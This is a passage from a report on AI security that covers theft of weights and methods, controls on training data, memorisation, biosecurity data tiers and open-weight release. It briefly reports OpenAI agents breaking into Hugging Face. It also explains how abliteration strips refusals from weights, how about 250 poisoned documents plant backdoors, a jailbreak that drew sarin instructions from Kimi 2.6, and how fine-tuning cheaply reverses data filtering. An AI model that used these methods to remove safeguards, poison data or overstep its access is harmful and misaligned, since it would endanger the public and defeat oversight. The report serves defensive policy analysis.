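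Compression weakens this defence as well. If the thief can shrink the file tenfold, stealing it takes 20 days instead of 200. That is still much better than a few hours, and the defences multiply each other's effect. Halving the permitted outflow, for example, doubles the time to 40 days.

### Why methods are harder to protect

None of this would stop a researcher from explaining a discovery to a friend. An algorithmic insight may be just the knowledge that an obvious idea does not work. Participants in RAND's second study said that even some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Their example was the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design that most language models use. Someone who already builds models could start reproducing it after a short explanation.

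A person may leak an unpublished method without realising it. At a conference, a competitor can ask why one approach worked better than another, and an honest technical answer may save that competitor months of experiments. Limits on outgoing data and checks on copying don't prevent this kind of leak because no file is transferred.

A method such as a training recipe may be in the code, an internal document, a presentation and the memories of everyone who worked on it. The finished weights can reveal some of it too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the weights first and adding further measures for methods.

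A stolen method, unlike stolen weights, does not give the thief a working model, so a criminal without chips, data and skilled engineers could only sell it. To a well-equipped competitor, it may be worth more than any one model because it can improve every model the competitor trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that, about every eight months, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.

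The framework keeps the nine categories of attack and lists 44 attack methods. Six are new, including risks from former employees, coaxing information out of staff and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Twenty experts took part, half of them in person at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They thought some routes, such as exposed passwords and former employees, were feasible even for amateurs, and they worried most about human contacts.

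### What secrecy costs researchers

The main defence for methods is to compartmentalise knowledge so that few people, or none, know everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to defend against the same five classes of attacker. From ISL2 upwards, each level divides knowledge more strictly than the one below.

ISL1 adds little to ordinary computer security. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it, and the company trains staff to be careful and has a proper procedure for people who leave. ISL3 makes these limits formal. The company labels documents by sensitivity and lists who may see each project. It also bans personal devices from AI research and monitors staff for unusual behaviour.

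ISL4 uses encryption to separate projects, so that even an administrator on one cannot read files from another. Researchers must accept limits on international travel, report certain relationships, and submit their publications and social media for review. They may work remotely only from approved fixed locations. At ISL5, they cannot work remotely on protected methods, nobody may belong to more than one of the most secret projects, and the company may need to provide living quarters on site.

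These rules interfere with how AI research works. A researcher who improves training data may need to know how the model is being designed, and progress often comes from combining the two kinds of work. Teams kept apart may also repeat each other's failed experiments. ISL4 also bans AI coding assistants that run on outside systems, because an assistant with access to the whole codebase can reveal one project's secrets to someone working on another. Developers that rely on AI for most of their code would have to run a restricted assistant for each project.

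Secrecy can also hinder safety. If only a small team knows how the company trained a model, fewer people can notice that the training rewarded bad behaviour, as some of the training behind OpenAI's July prototype did. Compartments need exceptions for safety reviewers, although each reviewer who can see across compartments is another person a spy might approach. Staff also need a reliable way to report concerns, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection starting at ISL2.

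The participants disagreed about whether the benefits of the stricter measures outweigh these drawbacks. Specialists from traditional cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals, while people with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered them essential against state attackers. Only one participant was listed as having expertise in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge the threats than the effect on research.

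Strict secrecy is probably worthwhile for only a few methods. Some methods lose their value within weeks because competitors discover them independently, which might happen before a company has decided who may read the document. Publishing others can benefit medicine or safety research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave the choice to developers and accept that a company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2. For most research, ISL2 is a sensible minimum and ISL3 is realistic, since defence contractors already work under similar rules. ISL4 and ISL5 make sense only for a method that would give a hostile state a large and lasting advantage.

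### What developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published security commitments, but these are hard to compare because the companies use different terms and often revise their commitments.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted the ASL-3 standard, which is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders from stealing model weights. The standard does not cover states that specifically target the company, or insiders with advanced access to the systems that process weights. Anthropic said it had introduced two-person approval for access to weights and preliminary limits on outgoing data. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy behind the standard.

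xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 also stops short of states. It says that the company's security is sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends RAND's SL2 for models that could substantially help with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 is surprisingly low for weapons, because it does not try to stop insiders like Linwei Ding, an employee who stole files from Google.

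OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires stronger security for models that it rates "High" in a dangerous capability. It lists types of control, such as restricted access, several layers of defence and independent audits, but does not tie them to a RAND level. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025 limits access to its riskiest models to a small number of experts. It commits Meta to protecting against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which leaves Meta considerable freedom to reject measures as too expensive.

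In their 2025 policies, the two companies that specified which attackers they aimed to stop both excluded the most serious state operations. Google DeepMind went as far as SL4, but only recommended it, and for models with abilities it might not yet have built.

Outsiders can read what a company promises in these documents, but it is much harder for them to check whether the company keeps those promises. For example, a company can truthfully report that it requires two-person approval without mentioning that an old server has no such control. RAND says that judging which security level a real system meets is difficult and even controversial, and that its lists of measures are not a standard for certifying companies. Skilled outsiders could provide good evidence by trying to steal the weights with the company's permission, much as David Rein of METR attacked some of Anthropic's monitoring systems.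 Such tests are rare, and the company decides how much to publish about them.

The experts in Gekker and colleagues' report ranked better ways to audit AI companies seventh in importance, which suggests that no accepted method exists yet. Several of the report's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and could profit from this recommendation. They disclose the conflict, and independent reviewers checked whether it had influenced the results. The recommendation is still reasonable, because a law requiring developers to secure their weights would need a way to check whether they had.

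At SL4, RAND also wants developers to keep important details of their defences secret, so companies that are better protected against states will reveal less about how they protect themselves. For internal deployment, Charnock and colleagues propose public summaries backed by confidential details, an approach that would suit security too.

### How close anyone is to SL5

RAND stated in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, parts of the work could take years, and developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

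Two years later, only some of the parts exist. Confidential computing works on AI chips but leaves their memory unencrypted. Rinberg and colleagues present their checks on answers as a way to move from SL3 towards SL4 and as a basis for SL5, but have tested the checks only on fairly small models. The sealed module for weights is still a proposal. None of the five companies promises SL5 in the commitments described above. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the equivalent level of protection for methods to take years too, because it needs special buildings, vetted staff and separate suppliers for different projects.

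The top priority in Gekker and colleagues' ranking was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. This would make theft riskier, which is useful if no company can reliably prevent it. But deterrence depends on identifying the thief, and a careful state may leave no sign that it has copied anything.

An unreleased model could come closer to SL5 than a public one. RAND wants weights that are not in public use to stay on a completely isolated network, and a developer can do that with a model that has no customers. But the developer would have to give up much of the internal use that makes such a model valuable, because an agent on an isolated network can't browse the web or work on the company's ordinary systems.

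RAND's figures may need revision even for the isolated network. RAND would allow up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave it. At that rate the 1.4-terabyte model would take 28 months to copy, but a version compressed to a hundredth of its 16-bit size would be 56 gigabytes and take about five weeks. A thief would still have to get every transfer past several reviewers, so the network's security would depend mainly on whether the reviewers recognised what they were approving.

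## Controlling training data

RAND left training data out of its security levels partly because developers rarely have exclusive control of it. Controls on data therefore have to start earlier than controls on weights, sometimes before a developer has the data. The right control also depends on what is wrong with the dataset.

| Reason for control | Example | What can go wrong | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
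| Personal or confidential content | Medical records, private conversations | The data leak, or the model repeats them | Collect less, remove identifying details, limit access |
| Copyright and licence terms | Novels from a pirate library | The developer had no right to copy the text, or the model reproduces it | Record the source and licence of each work, then pay for it or leave it out |
| Hazardous knowledge | Experiments on how viruses spread | The model helps someone cause serious harm | Limit access at the source, filter the data before training |
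| Tampering | Web pages planted to corrupt a model | The model has a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger | Check sources, record hashes, sign datasets |

One control on training data can rarely replace another. A hospital can prove that nobody has altered its patient records, but the records still contain private information. A company may have a valid licence for virology data that it should not put into a public model. Controls can also conflict. Publishing a dataset lets outsiders find pirated books and planted documents in it, but also exposes any personal or hazardous content. The public summary of training data that EU law requires for general-purpose models avoids some of that exposure but would not reveal a planted document.

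### What a model memorises

A model has memorised a text if someone can reconstruct the text from the model. Getting the model to write it out is called extraction. Companies facing copyright lawsuits tend to say models hold only statistical patterns, while authors say models are copying machines.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested both claims on 14 models and 200 books. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers have used for training. The team cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every 10 characters. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of a passage and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50:

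probability of extraction = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The product is tiny unless every p is close to 100%. At 90% per token, it is about 0.5%. The team counted a passage as memorised if the product reached 0.1%, which takes an average of about 87% per token. As a check, the team ran the same test on books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came near the threshold.

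Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages sampled from Books3, but it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given just the first few words of the first Harry Potter novel, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book. About 43% of that novel lay in passages that the model would complete correctly at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, by a novelist who sued Meta, the figure was 0.12%. The results also varied between models trained on Books3. When the threshold was lowered to one correct completion in 100 attempts, the share of the Harry Potter novel was 91% for Llama 3.1 70B, 25% for an older Llama model of similar size and 0.4% for Pythia 12B.

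A low average rate of memorisation doesn't prove that a particular work is safe. Cooper and colleagues suspected that models memorise popular books more because pieces of them appear in many places, which is a reason to remove duplicates before training. A private record that appears once is probably at less risk than a famous novel, but it isn't necessarily safe.

Because training stores memorised text in the weights, leaking the weights can also leak training data. Cooper and colleagues could calculate the probabilities because they had the weights. A thief could do the same, with no limit on the number of attempts and no filter to block the answers. Filters on commercial services do not fully prevent extraction. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered text of copyrighted books from all four commercial models they tested, including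 almost the whole of some books from one model.

The risk matters most for models trained on private data. If the intruder at Fireworks copied customers' incomplete models, those files may contain fragments of the customers' data. The intruder would still have to find the fragments, and guessing the opening of an unknown medical record is much harder than looking up the opening of a novel.

A developer can reduce this risk before training. The NSA's guidance *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, suggests masking, which replaces real names and other details with realistic substitutes, and differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result. In the basic definition of differential privacy, adding or removing one record can change the probability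 of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so an ε of 0.1 allows a change of about 10%. Developers enforce the limit by adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate and can take a lot of computing power.

The guidance also recommends giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input data. The same rule would make sense for weights, so that a model trained on confidential records gets at least as much protection as the records.

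A model that has memorised copyrighted work may itself be an illegal copy. Ahmed and colleagues summarise the first rulings. Two American courts found that training can be lawful "fair use", within limits, but in neither case had the writers who sued shown that the model could reproduce much of their work. A German court found that text memorised in a model can infringe copyright, but that ruling is under appeal. Cooper and colleagues point out that courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which could mean destroying a model.

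### Graded access to biological data

Masking the patient's name makes a medical record less sensitive, but data from an experiment that shows how a virus becomes more infectious can't be made safer in the same way, because the dangerous part is also the scientific result. The alternative is to control who gets the data.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues for controls on biological data. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed the general idea after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. The paper's proposal assumes that models need the data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) supports that assumption, as it predicts that biological AI tools will keep learning from large datasets.

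*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL) according to what a model could learn from the data.

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
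| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Verified identity, hardware login keys |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use, work inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural forms | Screening in advance, the strictest monitoring |

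At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to the data instead of downloading anything, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already work this way with patient records, using a system called OpenSAFELY. Nobody has shown that this approach works for training large AI models, which would need far more computing power inside the secure environment.

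Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, partly because models can memorise that data. If a model can reproduce restricted sequences, anyone with its weights may not need access to the database. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) tests for memorisation in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, by prompting it with short opening segments of sequences and comparing its continuations with the training data.

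#### Who would decide

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would write the rules on which viruses, experiments and quantities of data belong at each level. Scientists would classify a project before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying types of experiment, and researchers could appeal to an independent body.

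The rules would bind private companies as well as publicly funded scientists. If Congress is slow to act, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, could introduce its own rules first. In the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026), Pannu and Bloomfield, who helped write the proposal, discuss enforcing it through conditions on NIH grants, as well as a mandatory federal system. Grant conditions would be quicker to introduce but would not cover privately funded laboratories.

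#### Objections from open science

Scientists have reason to expect delays. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, that some decisions look arbitrary and that appeals are difficult or impossible. They propose deadlines and appeals in response. The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human-data access policy* describes a similar dispute, in which brain-imaging researchers oppose a plan to make federally funded scientists share certain human data only through controlled repositories.

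*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) points out that academic careers reward people for releasing data and tools openly, while a controlled system needs somebody to pay for hosting. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using public money to build a shared secure environment and user fees to help run it.

Rapid data sharing helps scientists develop tests and vaccines, so the proposal would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But that pathogen's data may also be the most dangerous, and nobody can restrict them again after the outbreak. The exception is still right because patients benefit immediately and misuse is only a possibility, but the system will lose control of some of its most sensitive data.

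Some data may also be assigned to the wrong level. The levels are based on the assumption that data from experiments on what a virus does is more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, yet some models already use sequences to predict how well viruses will thrive, without such experiments. Bloomfield and colleagues call their categories preliminary and say they would need revision if models can learn enough from sequences.

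The proposal covers only newly created data. That makes it more practical, since large collections of viral sequences are already public, but it also limits what BDL-1 can achieve. The case for controls is stronger at BDL-3 and BDL-4, where new experiments are expensive, few laboratories can do them and the results may not exist anywhere else. A country with looser rules could still publish the same kind of data.

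### Leaving hazardous data out of training

Developers can also filter existing data. The makers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms with complex cells), and the makers of ESM3, a protein model, excluded viral proteins from its open version. Both exclusions were voluntary, and both made the models worse at tasks involving viruses. Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the *Science* article, said that developers have had to guess which data are risky because no expert guidance identifies them (quoted in Euronews, 2026).

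Several developers of large language models say they filter their training data, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result. The researchers therefore trained their own models, with 6.9 billion weights each, on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data without documents on biological threats.

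The filter had two stages. The first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers, which was about 8% of the main training documents. The second used a small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, to identify harmless documents among those flagged and restore them. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

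The team tested the models with harmless questions about biology related to weapons. A model could score 46% on the original multiple-choice test by always choosing the longest answer, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge, including of ordinary biology.

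O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models, or training them further on a smaller dataset. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Still, 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the original training data.

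Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models could answer questions about a hazardous subject when given the relevant text, as a model with a search tool would be. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of such text, helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training and supplied text together. Filtering does not seem to work on general behaviour such as abusiveness either. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works better for precise knowledge, which comes from relatively few documents, than for behaviour that a model can learn from almost anywhere.

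#### Later tests

The most direct test on biological models came in October 2026, when Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues trained versions of the protein model ESM-2 with between 8 million and 3 billion weights (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). They left viral proteins out of the training data for some versions, and in the strictest case also removed close relatives of those proteins from other organisms.

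The filter worked as intended at first. The largest filtered models became worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and stayed about as good on other proteins. But most of the decline came from the family of viruses that includes HIV. On some other families, including influenza's, the models' predictions got almost no worse.

Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost less than $80. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Neither figure includes the cost of obtaining the data. That cost is small for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public, but it could be the main obstacle for other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they used had cost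 over $200,000 to make.

This result weakens the case for relying on filtering but strengthens the case for controlling access to data. In the ESM-2 tests, leaving out some viral families had little effect on the model's performance on the others, and training on the rest did not make a model good at a missing family. Anyone trying to restore a missing ability would therefore need data on the relevant viruses. The tests measured skill with proteins, though, and nobody yet knows how to estimate the risk of harm from that skill.

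Researchers are looking for more durable methods. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and trained a model against it while the model learned everything else. With 1 billion weights, the model needed over 20 times as much further training to catch up on medicine as a model whose training data had only been filtered. If the same factor applied to the $80 attack on ESM-2, the cost would rise to about $1,600, which many individuals could still afford. The cost may increase for larger models, as it did in the tests on ESM-2, but nobody has published such a test at frontier scale.

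Better filters could also keep more of the useful data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens, because removing whole documents discards harmless text along with the hazardous parts. This could matter a great deal in medicine, where the same paper may help both a vaccine developer and an attacker.

### Detecting tampering

Filtering removes documents from the training data when the accurate information in them would be dangerous for a model to learn. In data poisoning, an attacker adds documents to the training data to corrupt the model. The aim may be to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase or pattern.

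*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 250 poisoned documents were enough to attack models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number needed stayed about the same as the models and datasets grew. At 1,000 tokens each, 250 documents would make up about a millionth of the largest dataset. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger datasets safer because the attacker would have to plant more text. If the percentage were 0.1%, for example, the largest dataset would require 260 million poisoned tokens.

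Anyone can publish 250 web pages, though an attacker would still have to get them into the training data. The largest model tested was also much smaller than a frontier model, but a developer can't assume that a huge dataset will dilute a small attack. Biological models have the same weakness, according to *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), which describes planting backdoors in two DNA models and calls for better records of where genetic data come from.

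The guidance from the NSA and its partners recommends three main tools:

- **Hashes.** A program calculates a short fingerprint of a dataset when it arrives and again before training. If anyone has changed even one character in between, the fingerprints will differ.
- **Digital signatures.** An attacker who can change the file may also be able to replace the recorded hash. The person responsible therefore signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The creator signs the original, and whoever makes a later change signs the new version.
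- **A provenance ledger.** The developer signs its provenance record and lets people add entries but not alter old ones, so no single employee can secretly rewrite the history.

These tools are good at detecting changes to a dataset after it arrives. They also help with datasets that are lists of web addresses, because someone can buy an expired address and put new content there. If the curator recorded a hash of each original page, a developer who downloads the pages later can reject those that have changed.

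A hash cannot show that a document was trustworthy to begin with. If an attacker plants a page before anyone collects it, the developer will record and sign a poisoned dataset. The guidance therefore advises developers to check data for malicious or inaccurate material before accepting it, and to ask suppliers to certify that their datasets contain no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known compromises, a supplier can honestly sign it without having noticed a new attack. Finding 250 unusual documents among billions is still a research problem.

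If someone discovers poisoned pages that the checks missed, a developer with a good ledger can look up which datasets included them and which checkpoints were trained on those datasets. Without the ledger, the developer might have to treat every model as suspect. The guidance is voluntary, however, and its main audience is organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and power grid operators. Applying it to trillions of tokens from the open web would be a much bigger job.

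### What deletion cannot undo

Once high-risk biological data is on the open web, nobody can take it back, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes. The same is true of books and personal details. Taking down a web page or deleting one developer's copy doesn't remove the copies in other people's datasets. Access controls work best for unpublished data.

When a developer deletes its own copy of the data, ordinary deletion can leave the contents recoverable, so the NSA guidance recommends overwriting the drive or destroying the encryption key before anyone reuses the drive. The developer would have to do this for the raw collection, the cleaned version, the training mix and any backups, and it can find them all only if it kept good records. An append-only ledger is compatible with deletion because it can keep a deleted document's hash and deletion date without keeping the document.

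Controlling training data doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. If Llama's developers deleted every copy of *1984*, Llama 3.1 70B could still reproduce the book. Machine unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, but they are only a partial solution. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred or fewer steps of further training can consistently undo the existing methods. Unlearning may be good enough for a model available only through a company's interface, where customers can't retrain it freely, but it gives little protection once the weights leak.

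The reliable way to remove the influence of data from a model is to train it again without that data. For the larger Olmo 3 model, that could mean repeating up to 56 days of work on 1,024 chips. If the data was added only during post-training, the developer can restart from the last checkpoint before it was added and repeat much less. The developer would then have to delete the later checkpoints and any models it distilled from them, because those may have learned the same material. Copies of the weights that have already left the company would still contain whatever the model learned from the data.

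## Open release and unauthorised disclosure

Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023, and Meta then chose to publish the weights of its next model, Llama 2, which also put them beyond its control. Many companies have published weights since. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. American technology companies then began campaigning against restrictions on open weights, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes.

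### What publication changes

When a company sells access to a closed model, every request passes through servers it controls. The company can refuse a request, keep a record, ban an account or replace the model at any time. It can do none of this once people run the model on their own machines. If the company later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make users switch to it.

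In a June 2026 order, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide. This would not have been possible with models that people had already downloaded.

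Monitoring also becomes much harder. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with open-weight models, whose developers often cannot see who uses the models or for what.

Users can also remove the safeguards by editing the weights. One common method, called abliteration, needs no further training. Arditi and colleagues described the underlying technique in 2024. They gave a model harmful and harmless requests, recorded the average internal activity for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction r that goes with refusing. They then changed each weight matrix W that feeds into this internal activity:

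new W = W − r rᵀ W

The edited model can no longer produce activity in the direction r, so it mostly stops refusing and otherwise works much as before. CBS News reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated". Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has an abliterated version.

The same freedom lets legitimate users study a model's internal activity, keep confidential data on their own computers and retrain the model for a particular job. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

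Few people can run the largest open models at home. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, so most users have to rent access from a hosting company, which can monitor them if it chooses to.

### The case for publishing weights

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, sets out the American industry's case. It had 25 signatories at first (Fortune, 2026), 77 within three days according to the trade news site PPC Land, and 235 by 2 August according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The signatories include Google and OpenAI, whose best models are closed, but not Anthropic. Many have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run them.

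The economic argument for open release is that a start-up, hospital or university can adapt a published model without paying to train one. Any cloud company can also offer the model, and competition keeps the price close to the cost of computing. A congressional report from November 2026, which Uren summarises, found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August, 60% of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's figures exclude models that companies run privately, so they may understate the use of open-weight models. A company with its own copy is also protected if its supplier withdraws the model, as Anthropic did in June.

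Researchers need weights for experiments that a company's interface doesn't allow. Cooper and colleagues used weights to calculate how much of a book each model had memorised, and Rinberg and colleagues used open models to test a defence against theft. If every capable model were closed, outsiders would need the developer's permission to do this kind of work.

Open weights can also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first tried leading closed models. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Hugging Face reported that the analysis took hours instead of days and that the credentials in the attackers'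 logs never left the company.

A scheme that gave vetted security teams a less restricted closed model could have prevented the refusals if Hugging Face had joined before the attack. Hugging Face would still have had to send the credentials to an outside company. It advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

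The letter's signatories also argue that closed models aren't safe by default, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways outsiders don't notice. The law firm Mishcon de Reya draws a similar lesson from the Hugging Face attack, which did not involve open weights. The incident does show that keeping a model closed is not enough, but OpenAI could lock down its prototype's weights and stop all use of it within days of discovering what had happened, which nobody could have done with a published model.

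### The case for caution

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the letter on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, increase competition in at least some uses and give customers more control.

His objection concerns models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. He argues that open weights may make such models more dangerous because it is very difficult to apply safeguards or monitor use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. He doubts the signatories' claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that attackers would gain more, because a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly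 make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending the population would take years at best.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 says open-weight models have significant benefits for research and business, especially for people with few resources. But it also warns that developers can't recall the models, that users can remove safeguards more easily, and that misuse outside a monitored service is harder to prevent or trace.

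The letter's signatories accept most of these facts, including that developers can't control weights once they are published and that modified versions are difficult to trace. The main disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more, and the answer may differ between fields. An investigator and a hacker can use the same model on the same day, as the Hugging Face case suggests. A vaccine maker, however, also needs clinical trials and factories, which a model can't supply.

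Amodei proposes mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would let the results determine whether a particular open model is too risky. He also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against large-scale distillation. Anthropic would gain from anything that slowed its cheaper competitors, but the proposed tests would apply to its own models too. A useful test of an open-weight model would have to cover what the model can do after someone removes its refusals and cheaply trains it further.

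### Marginal risk

Whether a model can give dangerous advice is only part of the problem, since people may be able to get the same advice elsewhere. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

In Mindgard's test of Kimi 2.6, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, a researcher interfered with the model's instructions and got it to respond as though it were in a secure test environment. CBS News reports that over the course of a week it produced instructions for bombs and for sarin, a nerve agent. This appears to be strong evidence against publishing the weights.

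The marginal risk depends on what a would-be poisoner could do without Kimi 2.6. That person could read published chemistry, use an older open model without safeguards or try to get around the safeguards of a closed model, whose provider might notice and ban the account. Kimi adds answers to repeated follow-up questions and more privacy, but it doesn't supply the ingredients, the equipment or the skill to handle a nerve agent safely. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had trained chemists and its own chemical plant.

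The marginal risk of publishing this one model therefore looks small for sarin, but to confirm that, Mindgard would have had to give similar people the same task with and without Kimi and compare how far they got. The result might also be quite different for a more capable model and a virus.

Measuring marginal risk only against the latest release can hide how much risk has accumulated. If each of ten successive open models makes an attack 5% more likely to succeed than the one before, together they raise the chance of success by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Evaluators can catch this cumulative increase by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

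### How long secrecy gives protection

Keeping a model closed protects against a dangerous ability only until somebody publishes another model that has it. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, estimated from two models that the lag on cybersecurity tasks was four to seven months.

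Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If the Institute's range applied to it, an open-weight model with similar hacking skills would arrive between early August and early November. The gap between the two models would be about six weeks longer if counted from the start of internal use.

Open models lag by four months in general, but the lag may be longer or shorter for a particular dangerous skill, and it may change over time. Amodei believes that distillation helps Chinese developers stay within a few months of American ones. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic introduced new defences that, by its own estimate, cut the reasoning text copiers could extract by 90 to 99%. If distillation is a major reason for the short lag, such defences should make open models fall further behind, unless copiers move to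 less protected services.

The value of a four-month head start depends on what defenders can do in that time. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, so four months allows software makers about one round of repairs, though customers who are slow to install updates will remain exposed. In biology, Amodei expects a defence to take years, and four months is a small part of that. One developer can't solve that problem through secrecy if others later publish models with the same ability.

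The lag also limits what a thief gains. Someone who steals a model on launch day has it about four months before an open equivalent appears, but waiting three months cuts that lead to about one month. Theft before launch gives the longest lead, which is a good reason to apply the strictest security to unreleased models and relax it as comparable open models appear.

### A leak compared with a release

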